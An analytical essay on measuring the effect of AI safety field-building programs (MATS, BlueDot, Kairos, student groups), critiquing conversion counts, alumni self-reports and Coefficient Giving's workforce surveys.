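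The counts are also rough. Both columns are probably too low, because current participants haven't had time to do another fellowship and Clay thinks people often leave less prestigious programs off LinkedIn. He reports nine links between GovAI and IAPS, a policy institute with its own fellowship, but his table shows only four IAPS alumni who had done any other fellowship. The two counts must cover different people, or one of them is wrong.

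Over a tenth of alumni go on to another fellowship, which Clay says "doesn't feel enormously efficient" because these nine programs are supposed to lead directly to jobs. One reader, who had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, compared repeat fellowships to students taking several internships before they graduate. Another pointed out that changing careers might take three months for some people and six for others, in which case a second fellowship would be the rest of the training.

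It could equally be a way to get by when there are no jobs. By December 2024, 17% of the fellows in MATS's spring 2024 extension had not found employment. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey was working on a project at the part-time AI Safety Camp, which is not an obvious next step after MATS. A commenter on *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* worries that short-term positions are creating a "gig economy" like the one in early-career academia, and that mid-career people will have less patience for it.

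The order of jobs on a profile doesn't show which explanation is right, because a fellow who turned down a job to learn a new skill looks the same as one who applied for many jobs and got no offers. Programs could ask returning fellows what else they applied for and whether they got any offers. They could also ask whether fellows came back for the mentorship or mainly for the stipend, as one of Clay's readers wondered. Those who mainly needed money might do as well with a research grant, which would free a mentor for someone else.

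## Conversion counts for courses and student groups

Most people who take an introductory course or join a student group are a long way from a job in AI safety, if they want one at all. Organizers can still count how many people heard about the program, applied, turned up, finished, joined another program and eventually found work. A conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who reach a later one, and the rates multiply. If $N_0$ people hear about a course and $c_1,\dots,c_k$ are the shares who get through each stage after that, the number who end up with jobs is

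$$N_0\times c_1\times c_2\times\cdots\times c_k$$

In summer 2021, about 260 people applied to an early round of the course that BlueDot Impact grew out of. The organizers accepted 168 of them (65%), and around 120 of those (71%) attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, which is about 46% of applicants. If a quarter of the 120 had then joined another program, and a third of those had found safety jobs, ten people would have found safety jobs this way, or about 4% of applicants.

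Raising any one rate by half would produce half as many jobs again if the other rates stayed the same, but they rarely do. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, but Kairos says that many of the new ones were weaker and that the number of good applications grew more slowly. Programs can also improve their later rates by being more selective at the start. *AI Safety University Organizing*, which collects the views of organizers from 13 student groups, reports that they voted nine to two for accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory courses. The organizers also liked applications that take at least 15 minutes, because these deter people who would probably drop out. Such screening may be a good use of a small group's time, but it raises the completion rate without teaching participants any more.

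### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot has published one of the few counts that follow people from application to career. For its 2022 alignment course, which cost £440 per student, it received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Based on CVs, LinkedIn profiles and application answers, BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni and searched for each of them online, and found 123 (36%) working on AI safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

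The 342 are people who received offers, and in 2022 BlueDot had no reliable record of who attended the sessions or did the readings, so the 123 "graduates" could include people who left after a week or never came. However, BlueDot searched for everyone, including people who ignored the survey, and presumably counted anyone it couldn't trace as not working in the field.

At £440 for each of 342 students, the course cost about £150,000, or £1,430 for each of the 105 newcomers. That is cheap only if the course caused all of them to enter the field, and 85 of the 105 had written in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, because they either intended to do something else or hadn't planned a career. If only those 20 count, the cost is about £7,500 each.

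BlueDot believes that most of the 20 people would not have been in the field without the course, but by the end of its write-up it attributes all 20 to the course. If the right number were 15, the cost would be about £10,000 per person.

The answers on an application form aren't a very good guide to what would have happened without the course, though. Applicants had a reason to sound committed, so some of the 85 may have been less decided than they claimed, and the course may have made up their minds. Equally, the 20 had all chosen to apply for a course on AI alignment, whatever they wrote about their careers. Jamie Bernardi, who co-founded BlueDot and helped run the 2022 course, wrote in 2024 that "people take your course because they're already interested in the ...", and that organizers would therefore never know which later steps the course had caused. Most of his students had read a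 book or a few blog posts about AI safety before they applied.

BlueDot also says it helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them. This is plausible, and it could be worth more than the 20 new entrants, but BlueDot doesn't estimate how much sooner they found those roles.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

If we subtract 18 from 123, we credit the course with every change in its students' careers over about two years. The field was growing fast in that time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. At a steady growth rate, the field would have roughly doubled in two years, to about 785 people. New organizations were hiring, and they could hire people who had never taken the course. Some students would also have graduated in the meantime, and most people can't take a full-time job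 until they graduate.

If the number of safety workers among BlueDot's students had grown at the same rate as the field, it would have risen from 18 to about 35. This isn't a fair benchmark, because a growing field recruits mainly from people who are already interested, as BlueDot's students were. The 105 newcomers are equal to more than a quarter of the roughly 385 workers the field gained. The course may have been extraordinarily effective, or a large share of the people thinking of entering the field in 2022 may have applied for it.

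The 108 applicants who got no offer could help to separate these explanations. They lived through the same two years of growth, and they too had been interested enough to apply. BlueDot had asked for their CVs or LinkedIn profiles, so it could work out how many were in the field at the start and look them up again later. The estimate would then be

effect = rise among those offered a place − rise among those not offered one

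The rise among those offered a place was 31 percentage points. If the rise among the 108 who were not had been 15 points, the estimated effect would be 16 points, or about 54 people at £2,800 each. If it had also been 31 points, the estimated effect would be zero. With a comparison group of only 108, the 16-point estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, which is still precise enough to distinguish a large effect from none.

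Selection bias would probably inflate the estimate, since the applicants BlueDot rejected were presumably weaker on average. Some of the 108 may have taken a later round or worked through the public curriculum alone, which would lower it. BlueDot would also have to use only public records for both groups, since its survey went to alumni, who could have reported jobs that don't appear on a profile. Even so, a rough figure for the 108 would be better evidence of the course's effect than a more exact figure for the 123.

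### Student groups

Student groups tend to have more data on attendance than on careers. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes the autumn of 2022, when about 15 students who met weekly to read papers expanded into two large organizations. Their introductory course attracted over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130. About 60 were still attending late in the term, which is 46% of those enrolled and about a quarter of those who applied. A governance program kept 14 of its 15 participants.

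More people dropped out at MIT than at Harvard. The organizers suspected this was because MIT's group had no office, started later in the term and had fewer friends taking the course together. They also found that participants' favorite material, on recent attempts to work out what happens inside AI models, came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many people had left. These findings are useful to organizers, who could get them only from attendance records, but they don't show whether the 70 or so people who left were ever likely to work on AI safety.

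In spring 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported that the Harvard group had 35 members, with roughly 50 other students in its fellowship. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records a later grant of $1.17 million toward the running costs of the Harvard and MIT groups. AISST (2024), as the Harvard group is now called, reported that four members had published work on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, over one summer. But one of the four was a postdoc, and another, Samuel Marks, had organized the 2022 introductory course and had since become a researcher at Anthropic. Papers by people who helped build the group, as Marks did, are weak evidence of what it does for newcomers.

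A smaller group at the University of British Columbia tried to measure whether its course changed anyone's plans. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh report that they accepted 32 of 58 applicants in their first term. At the first and last sessions, they asked participants to rate anonymously how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Twenty-two people answered the first time and 16 the second, and the answers hardly changed. If the least interested people dropped out, the average would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind, so the true shift may have been even smaller.

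Josh had hoped that hearing the arguments would redirect many students, since they often put little thought into choosing a career, but he now doubts it. The group also tried to get participants to do short research projects. Nobody completed one over the mid-term break, and only two people came to a later hackathon, which was held just before finals. Still, about seven of the more than 50 people who took part in the group's programs now work on AI safety, and Josh guesses that the group influenced at least some of them.

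The best career figure comes from the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, which placed at least 15 members in AI safety roles in 2025–26. Its organizers call this an outlier year. With around 100 groups running, a few will have a very good year partly by luck, and those groups are more likely to publish their results. The organizers' main advice is to spot promising people early and spend a lot of time on them. This may well be right, but it raises the same problem as cream-skimming.

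### Kairos and its 80 people

Kairos works through student groups, so it is one step further from the careers it hopes to change. Its Pathfinder program offers mentoring and gives each group $500 at the start, followed by a longer-term budget. In 2025 Kairos took over the funding of AI safety groups from Open Philanthropy, which said Kairos had a strong team and a substantive record of supporting groups. Reach is the easiest thing for Kairos to count. For example, it says Pathfinder's predecessor supported organizers at over 35 universities.

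The effect of this support depends on what the organizers would have done without it. Lucy and Josh decided to start their group after meeting other organizers at a workshop, and then got help with planning and funding applications from Pathfinder's predecessor. Their university had no visible AI safety community before that, so quite possibly no group would have formed otherwise. An established group with its own office and staff would probably have continued without the support.

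Kairos has tried once to track whether its participants went on to AI safety jobs. When it announced its $50 million from Coefficient Giving, it said a "shallow retrospective" had identified around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs. An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff then checked each person it found and whether their employer met a fairly high bar. Kairos calls the figure conservative, which is probably right, because these checks would remove people the agent wrongly included but wouldn't find those it missed.

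Kairos reports the 80 without saying how many people went through its programs. The 80 would be 16% of 500 participants, or 4% of 2,000. The count covers all of Kairos's programs, so it isn't a result for Pathfinder alone. Kairos also took over SPAR and a workshop series from other organizations, and it doesn't say whether the 80 include people who took part before the takeover.

Kairos thinks that a large fraction of these careers are mainly due to its work, because it reaches people early, many of the 80 had been involved only with its programs, and it surveys participants before and after. The second reason helps divide credit between Kairos and other training programs, but someone who attended nothing else might still have read about AI safety online and applied for the same job without Kairos. The retrospective alone is not enough to judge the $50 million grant, since the announcement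 doesn't say that the grant depended on it, and Coefficient Giving may have had much better evidence.

### Early signs of later work

By the time BlueDot collected career data on its 2022 students, it had started tracking attendance and readings, rewritten the exercises, hired paid facilitators who each led several groups, and automated most of the administration. The 36% figure comes from a version of the course that BlueDot no longer runs. Any program that waits two years for career data has this problem, so organizers mostly rely on measures they can collect within weeks.

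One of BlueDot's early measures can fall while another rises. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reported that 67% of participants attended the eighth session, down from 71% in the March round, but 50% completed a project, up from 36%. Reviewers rated 56% of the projects as high-quality, up from 42%. If each project had one author, the share of participants who produced a high-quality project rose from about 15% to 28%. Whether the June course was better for the field depends on whether attendance or projects are more closely related to later work. Nobody seems to have published a test of this for an AI safety course.

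Career intentions are another early measure, but the results can depend on how organizers ask about them. After the summer 2021 course, participants reported on average a 10% increase in the likelihood that they would pursue a career in AI safety. The organizers asked for the likelihoods before and after the course in the same survey, because applicants might exaggerate their interest to get a place. But people who enjoyed a course may underestimate how interested they were beforehand, and only 83 of the 168 participants answered. The Canadian group asked at two separate times and found little change. The two groups had different students, so the survey method may not explain the difference in results. Neither result shows that stated intentions lead to jobs.

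The closest thing to a proper test comes from a student group for effective altruism, not AI safety. In *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive*, Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside compared the interview scores of people admitted to their fellowship with a ranking of how involved they later became in the group. The correlations in four cohorts were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, where 1 would mean the scores predicted the ranking perfectly and 0 that they didn't predict it at all.

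Each cohort was so small that its result could be a fluke; the 95% interval for the second runs from −0.37 to 0.69. Pooling the four gives a correlation of about −0.04, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to 0.30, which makes a strong relationship unlikely among the people Yale admitted. Readers of the post objected that those people had all scored fairly well, and a score can separate good applicants from bad ones without ranking the good ones correctly. McCurdy and Woodside replied that in some semesters they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. A group at the London School of Economics also found no correlation between total scores and later engagement, though its scores were somewhat related to how well people contributed to discussions. Engagement with a student group is only an early measure, and the highest level on Yale's scale was becoming the group's president, a role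 many good researchers would hate.

Kairos thinks its most promising participants are starting to have an impact sooner. It used to estimate that this took one to three years, and now estimates five to nine months. It points to people leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety, so the change may be real. But data on recent participants can make a program look faster than it is, because those who will take longer haven't found jobs yet. If the time to find a job were spread evenly between zero and 36 months, a program that checked after nine months would count only the fastest quarter of participants, who would have taken four and a half months on average. Kairos doesn't say whether it allowed for this.

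BlueDot may be in the best position to find out which early measures predict a career in AI safety. It has attendance and project ratings for the June 2024 course, which ended more than two years ago, and it could look up where those students work now. If the students who completed good projects were much more likely to be working in the field, BlueDot could use projects to spot promising students early. It would need a different test to learn whether getting more students to complete projects leads to more careers in the field, since the students who finish may already be the most determined.

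## What participants say would have happened otherwise

Participants know things that career records don't show, such as what other offers they had. Some programs therefore ask alumni what they would have done if they hadn't taken part. Thomas-Walters found in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that every audited program that mentions a counterfactual relies on such answers.

### Ways of asking

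Evaluators can survey participants on how likely the same outcome would have been without the program, or how many months sooner the program brought it about. They can also offer labels for the program's influence, such as "pivotal" or "a nudge". A less direct question is whether participants would have attended without pay.

Suppose an engineer does five years of safety work after a fellowship. Without it, she would have had a 40% chance of never entering the field and a 60% chance of entering a year later. If $H$ is the number of years she works in the field, $p$ the chance that she would never have entered and $m$ the delay if she had, the expected gain is

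$$pH+(1-p)m = 0.4\times 5+0.6\times 1=2.6 \text{ years}$$

A survey question about only the chance of never entering would capture 2 of the 2.6 years. Asked only about acceleration, she might answer "one year". She could truthfully call the fellowship pivotal, because it was how she got in, or a nudge, because she would probably have got in anyway. A threshold, like the 30% one that the careers organization 80,000 Hours has used, puts answers of 35% and 95% in the same category.

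The question also has to specify whether "without the program" means that MATS had rejected the person or that MATS had never existed. If MATS had never existed, some of its mentors might have worked for other fellowships, which could then have taken more people.

### What MATS alumni said

In its 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni about research they had published during or since the program, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. When asked about speed, 14% said MATS had brought their publication forward by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six. Only 8% said MATS had made it "much higher" in quality. In a question about job applications, 92% said MATS had contributed to their progress. MATS could therefore report that it helped 92% of alumni or that it made a large difference to about a tenth, depending on the question.

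Only 68% of respondents, or 49 people, had published anything, so the 78% presumably refers to them and amounts to about 38 people. It also combines "probably" and "possibly", which are very different answers. If "probably" means a 75% chance that the publication would not have happened, and all 38 people meant "probably", MATS would be responsible for about 29 of their publications. If "possibly" means a 25% chance, and they all meant "possibly", it would be responsible for about 10.

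Even an exact figure would measure publications, not careers. The most common type of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong. A fellow who spends two months on a MATS project and then posts about it can truthfully say that the post would not exist otherwise, even if they would have spent those months on a different safety project and posted about that.

At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked its 63 fellows what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor (24%), followed by working at a technology company outside alignment (21%). Another 13% would have done independent alignment research with a mentor, and 13% would have taken classes. If nobody chose two categories, 37% expected to do alignment research even without MATS.

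An advantage of these answers is that fellows gave them before they knew how the program would turn out. But some of the plans may have been optimistic. One fellow would have taken an engineering job at an AI lab, "although this may not have been realistic". The question also covered only one winter, and someone who would have spent it writing ordinary software might still have moved into safety in the spring.

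The most common way alumni say MATS helped them depends on how their answers are grouped. In its written summary of the 2025 survey, MATS says that alumni named skills less often than networking or credentials. This is right if résumés, connections and references count as one category, which received 75 mentions, but skills were the most common single answer, with 32. The 2024 survey asked instead which parts of the program had been valuable, and 82% of alumni said that peers had provided at least a significant portion of the value, compared with 72% for mentorship.

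### Willingness to attend unpaid

In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the survey's most significant finding. She argues that people who would do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as its effect.

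That could be true, but the question was about pay, not alternatives. In an earlier survey, 35% of alumni said they would come for free. When MATS asked some of the alumni who named low figures why they had done so, they mentioned savings, jobs to return to, and the housing and food that MATS provides. Someone with savings may still badly need a mentor, and someone equally committed but without savings can't work unpaid. Some alumni may also be willing to forgo the stipend because they now know how much they gained from the program, which would suggest a large effect.

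The answers are more useful for setting stipends. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after the earlier survey, which let it accept about 18 more fellows. But the survey covered only alumni, so it missed anyone put off by a low stipend.

In his reply to Thomas-Walters, Kidd cited the survey but also argued that fellows who could get a full-time job at a safety organization would presumably take it, since MATS pays less and has less prestige. This is a good reason to think most fellows had no better offer at the time, but they might have had one six months later. Kidd says MATS's main goal is to get people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they get hired.

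### What founders said

Some of the strongest claims come from founders. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Jesse Hoogland was more cautious about Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training. He said the influence of MATS was "very hard to say", but thought something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, more than a year later. A founder of PRISM Eval ticked two answers, one saying that MATS had sped it up by more than six months and the other that possibly no version of it would have happened otherwise. These answers are compatible if the founder was unsure, but a probability and an estimate of the speedup in months would have been clearer.

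The statements that reach the public are often the less cautious ones. Kidd left out "very hard to say" when he quoted Hoogland in his reply to Thomas-Walters, though MATS had published the full answer. In *Jesse Hoogland*, a profile on MATS's website, Hoogland calls the program "the inflection point" that set him up to become a safety researcher. He didn't contradict himself, because he was talking about his career and not about Timaeus, but someone who read only the profile would get a stronger impression of what MATS did. Kidd also quoted Hobbhahn about Apollo in a fundraising appeal, which would be unlikely to include a founder who thought MATS had made no difference.

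Hobbhahn's claim is still stronger evidence than a high rating, because he gives a reason for it. In *Marius Hobbhahn*, his profile on MATS's website, he says that starting an organization is hard partly because the founders need to know and trust each other. An outsider could check whether Apollo's founders met through MATS and whether they had worked together before. If they did meet there, MATS probably deserves much of the credit for Apollo's existence, but not for everything Apollo has done, since its founders and staff might otherwise have done safety work elsewhere.

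### Comparing the answers with experiments

Alumni have reasons to give a program too much credit. They may be grateful or want the program to keep its funding, and some will need a reference from their mentor. They may also not know what would have happened without the program. Nobody has tested the accuracy of participants' answers for AI safety programs, but economists have done so for job training.

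*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2006) used a national experiment that randomly assigned disadvantaged Americans to job training or a control group. About 18 months later, interviewers asked trainees whether the program had "helped you get a job or perform better on the job". The table shows the share who said yes and the training's measured effect on earnings over those 18 months. The figures come from a later presentation of the work (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2012).

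| Group | Said it helped | Effect on earnings | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 63% | +$538 | ±$743 |
| Women | 65% | +$751 | ±$463 |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 | ±$908 |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 | ±$578 |

The young people, aged 16 to 21, were more positive than the adults, although the training had no clear benefit for them and may have reduced the young men's earnings.

Four groups are too few to establish a pattern, so Smith and colleagues also estimated effects for many smaller groups, defined by characteristics such as schooling and work history. They found little if any relationship between these effects and whether trainees said the program had helped. They then ranked trainees and controls by earnings and compared people at the same rank, which assumes that training didn't change anyone's place in the order. This gave a strong positive relationship for women, almost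 none for men and a negative one for both groups of young people. More than half of the trainees who earned nothing in the 18 months still said the program had helped.

Trainees were more likely to say yes if they had received an expensive service such as classroom training, if they were earning more, or if their earnings had risen since before the program. Smith and colleagues conclude that people use these shortcuts because they find it hard to imagine what would have happened otherwise. The rise in earnings was especially misleading because people tend to enter training when their earnings are unusually low, and many people's earnings would have recovered anyway. Alumni of a safety fellowship could make a similar mistake by crediting it with progress they would have made anyway as the field grew.

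This evidence isn't conclusive, because the question was vague, trainees may have had other benefits in mind, and the estimates for small groups were noisy. But other experiments also suggest that people have trouble separating a program's effect from change over time. Smith and colleagues describe one from 1984, in which Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students to a three-week study-skills class or a waiting list. The class didn't improve grades, but students who took it reported more improvement, mainly because they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time.

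Lam and Valencia (2019), in *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report*, surveyed 81 graduate students in education, who had been in their programs for about two and a half years on average. They randomly asked some how good their research skills were before joining, and others how good those skills would be now if they had never joined. The two sets of answers were virtually identical, as if the students would have learned nothing elsewhere in the meantime. The sample was small, and earlier experiments by other researchers found that such answers agreed modestly with those of real control groups. Still, MATS alumni who reason this way would credit MATS with everything they have learned since joining.

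### Better questions

The wording of the question may matter. In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (2021), Smith and colleagues compared participants' answers with measured effects in three experiments. They found essentially no relationship in two and a modest positive one in the third, a welfare reform in Connecticut. The Connecticut survey had asked people whether a time limit on benefits made them go to work sooner than they would have otherwise. They suspect that this wording explains the better result. This one result could have other causes, but it is some reason to ask alumni when they would have entered the field instead of whether a program helped.

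Participants can misjudge what would have happened otherwise even when asked for a numerical estimate. McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, surveyed entrants to a business-plan competition with prizes averaging $50,000. He asked winners for the percent chance that they would be running a firm if they had lost, and they overestimated how much winning had helped. Their answers also could not be used to identify which groups of participants had gained the most, which a program would need to know to choose its applicants well.

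Participants can also underestimate a program's effect. In *A Firm of One's Own*, Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues (2017) randomly offered poor young women in Nairobi business training with start-up capital, a cash grant or nothing. Women in the training group rated their chances of running a business without the program so highly that their answers implied it had reduced self-employment. This may be hindsight, since people who have learned to run a business can forget that they once didn't know how. Alumni of AI safety programs who now find the field familiar could make the same mistake.

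The same women were much more accurate about other people. They were asked to imagine 100 women like themselves whom the program had admitted and 100 whom it had not. Their answers implied, on average, that training raised self-employment by 12.3 percentage points, compared with 11.9 in the experiment. For the cash grant, their answers implied an increase of 10.6 points, compared with 12.9 in the experiment.

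An AI safety program could ask alumni to estimate how many of 100 similar applicants would be working in the field two years later if admitted, and how many if rejected. It would have to check the answers at least once against what happened to real rejected applicants, because fellows may mostly know other fellows, whereas the women in Nairobi may have known neighbors who missed out. Even if the estimates were accurate on average, they would not show which alumni the program had made a difference to.

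Participants' own accounts are hard to replace as evidence of what an individual would have done otherwise. A fellow knows whether they had a job offer or a place in another program, which can't be learned from a comparison group. Programs could ask about these alternatives when someone accepts a place, before gratitude or hindsight can affect the answer, and could ask to see the offers.

When MATS asked alumni about negative effects, a former machine-learning engineer said they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another alum said MATS had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. These answers are probably sincere, since alumni have reasons to keep such complaints to themselves.

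## Surveys of AI safety workers and employers

Alumni surveys and career records follow a program's participants over time. Surveys of AI safety workers instead ask people already in the field what brought them there. These surveys can identify influences that no program tracks, such as a blog or a friend, and they let respondents compare several programs instead of rating just one. But they miss everyone who attended the same programs and then did something else.

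### The 2020 survey

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a survey that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran in autumn 2020. Most respondents did, or hoped to do, work aimed at improving the long-term future, which included biosecurity and building the effective altruism community as well as reducing risks from AI.

According to Rose, Open Philanthropy chose whom to survey by having advisers in each field recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable and had come to look more valuable since mid-2017. Some of these advisers worked at organizations that respondents were asked about. Each respondent got $200 for answering questions that probably took about three hours, and 217 of the 242 people invited responded. Non-response is therefore a much smaller problem here than in MATS's alumni surveys, but the high response rate doesn't correct for how the invitees were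 selected. Rose reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities.

Respondents first thought of anything since their early teens that had made them likely to do more good than their peers, and picked the four most important factors. Later they saw a list of 34 organizations, writings and meeting places connected with effective altruism, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. Rose gave an item 1 point if it had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, with matching negative points for hindrance. Respondents also named the three items on the list that had helped them most.

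The influences that did well on most measures were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (mainly for its conferences), local and student groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Among the 34 items, organizations received 60–70% of the credit, writings 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. The open question also let people name individuals they had dealt with directly. When Rose included them, these individuals received about 30% of the credit and the organizations' share fell to about 40%.

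The answers depended on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents saw it on a list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences themselves. Rose suggests mostly ignoring its rank, since respondents knew who was asking and may have given it credit for funding other items. Local groups ranked first or joint first without a list, but fourth or seventh with one. Rose also read 50 people's answers closely and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves by choosing an item from the list over one they had earlier put among their top four factors.

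Open Philanthropy also weighted each respondent's answers by its best guess at the value of their career. This made OpenAI look much better, because OpenAI's employees tended to get high weights and to credit their employer. The results therefore depended on the funder's judgment about both whom to ask and how much each answer should count.

### The 2023 survey

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports results from a second survey, which Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving ran in 2023. The 329 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies and at research and policy organizations, as well as people early in their careers. The team again asked for the four most important influences without offering a list, and 60% of respondents named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. The table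 shows some of the most common answers, along with the main training programs.

| Influence | People naming it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| BlueDot's online AI course | 5 | 2% |

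MATS and BlueDot did poorly partly because they were new. Bergal says the survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, and both programs started in 2021. Rose estimated from the 2020 survey that two to four years often passed between people first hearing of these ideas and becoming involved enough for Open Philanthropy's advisers to recommend them.

A delay like that strongly favors older programs. Suppose two programs each bring ten people a year into the field, and each person takes three years to enter it. A program that has run for ten years will have 70 alumni in the field, while one that has run for four years will have ten. A survey of workers would make the older program look seven times as important, though the two are equally effective.

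Rethink Priorities' open survey of the effective altruism community has a broader sample. In 2024, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, 45% chose personal contacts and 34% chose GiveWell, with multiple answers allowed. Rethink Priorities also classified how 1,196 of them had first heard of effective altruism. About 31% heard of it through active promotion, such as a student group or an advertisement, and 24% through something the community had published. The other 45% heard of it without any outreach, for example from a friend.

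These people were joining effective altruism, not necessarily AI safety. Bergal thinks many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023 than do now, which is a reason to be careful with her own survey too.

### How Coefficient Giving uses the answers

Bergal uses the 2023 results to argue for more capacity-building, Coefficient Giving's term for field-building. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She reasons that someone who gets an equally talented friend to work in the field for life will nearly double their own impact, if it is feasible to change people's careers on purpose. She cites the surveys, along with testimonials she describes as partly cherry-picked, as evidence that this is feasible. She concludes that many recent hires at organizations such as Redwood Research and GovAI would do more good by starting or joining capacity-building organizations.

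The surveys are evidence that careers can be influenced, since so many people named a student group or a careers website when asked an open question about their whole lives. But the surveys can't show how many careers the next $150 million would change, and the 60% is probably too high even as a description of the field in 2023.

The main reasons to doubt the results, which Bergal acknowledges, are that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through capacity-building organizations, and that respondents knew a funder of such work was running the survey. For example, if half the respondents came through those organizations, and 80% of that half named a funded program compared with 40% of the rest, the overall figure would be 60%, but the figure for the whole field could be close to 40%. Bergal says her team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data, but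 she doesn't give a corrected figure.

Rethink Priorities published a check of this kind. When it excluded respondents who had reached its survey through 80,000 Hours, the share who called 80,000 Hours important fell from 59% to 53%, so the bias was modest. Coefficient Giving could run the same check by separating the respondents whom grantees supplied from the others.

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, cites the survey without its caveats. A section headed "Fieldbuilding works" cites it for the claim that over 60% of several hundred people in the field credited a specific project, but omits how Coefficient Giving found these people and that they answered in 2023. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in the result, since Coefficient Giving funds it and respondents named it second most often.

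### People who attended and never entered

Even a perfect sample of workers would leave out people who did not enter the field, who are needed for a comparison. Suppose 1,000 people work in a field and 600 of them took a particular course. The course's apparent effect depends on how many similar people took it and went elsewhere. The table shows a hypothetical group of 10,000 people with the same background and interests, including the 1,000 who entered the field.

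| Took the course | Entered, among those who took it | Entered, among those who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 400 of 8,000 (5%) |
| 6,000 | 600 (10%) | 400 of 4,000 (10%) |
| 8,000 | 600 (7.5%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) |

A survey of the 1,000 workers would give 60% in every row. More generally, let $s$ be the share of workers who took the course and $a$ the share of all similar people who took it. People who took the course are then $R$ times as likely to enter the field as those who didn't, where

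$$R=\frac{s/(1-s)}{a/(1-a)}$$

A survey of workers gives $s$ but not $a$. Even if an evaluator knew both, $R$ would include selection bias, because keener people are more likely to take the course.

Coefficient Giving asked people what had mattered to them, not just what they had attended, so a worker who found a course useless presumably wouldn't name it. This helps only as far as people can judge what they would have done otherwise, and the experiments on job training suggest that they often can't. Rose also points out that a survey of "success stories" will mostly miss people whom a group put off. If a student group recruits five people and drives away five others who would have entered the field, the five recruits may all praise the group in a survey that leaves out the other five.

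An evaluator could estimate $a$ by asking people who showed a similar interest at the same time the same questions. Members of student groups who later chose other careers would be a reasonable group to start with, if they were easy to trace and willing to answer.

### Dividing one career among several programs

Bergal's full table lists 426 mentions of influences by 329 people, an average of about 1.29 per person, even though it leaves out the rarer answers. If every organization and author in the table took credit for the career of each person who named them, they would together claim more careers than the survey has people.

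True counterfactual effects can also add up to more than 100%. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, told Bergal that Harvard's AI safety group was "probably fairly counterfactual" for him. He thought the same of a conversation with Redwood's chief executive at one of the group's retreats, and he called his internship at Redwood, which he did through MATS, necessary for his job there. If he is right about all three, he would not have got the job had any one of them been missing, so each has an effect of one job and the effects add up to three jobs, although he has only one.

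The opposite can happen when programs are substitutes. If someone did two fellowships and either would have been enough to bring them into the field, each fellowship has an individual effect of zero, because closing it alone would have changed nothing. Their combined effect is still one additional person in the field.

Rose split credit for overlaps in 2020. When someone named a coaching call with 80,000 Hours, for example, Rose gave half the credit to the organization and half to the coach. Splitting keeps the total at 100%, which is useful for describing where a group of people came from, but it is a poor guide to whether to close a program. A funder who gave Harvard's group a third of the credit for Kaufman's job would underestimate the loss from closing it.

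A list of someone's top four influences also doesn't show whether a program brought them into the field or only got them there sooner. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker who supports Bergal's argument, says a Coefficient Giving grant and the GovAI fellowship were very important to his career, but that he would probably have found his way into AI governance eventually. He and Kaufman could both list a fellowship in their top four, even though Kaufman may not have entered the field without one and Hazell may only have entered it sooner.

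### Asking employers

Employers, unlike workers and programs, are well placed to say whether somebody else would have done a job equally well, because they have seen the other candidates. Thomas-Walters found only one organization that had come close to using employers' knowledge. That organization, 80,000 Hours, sometimes suggests candidates to employers, and it reported 15 placements that "involved an organisation hiring a candidate who they weren't otherwise exploring".

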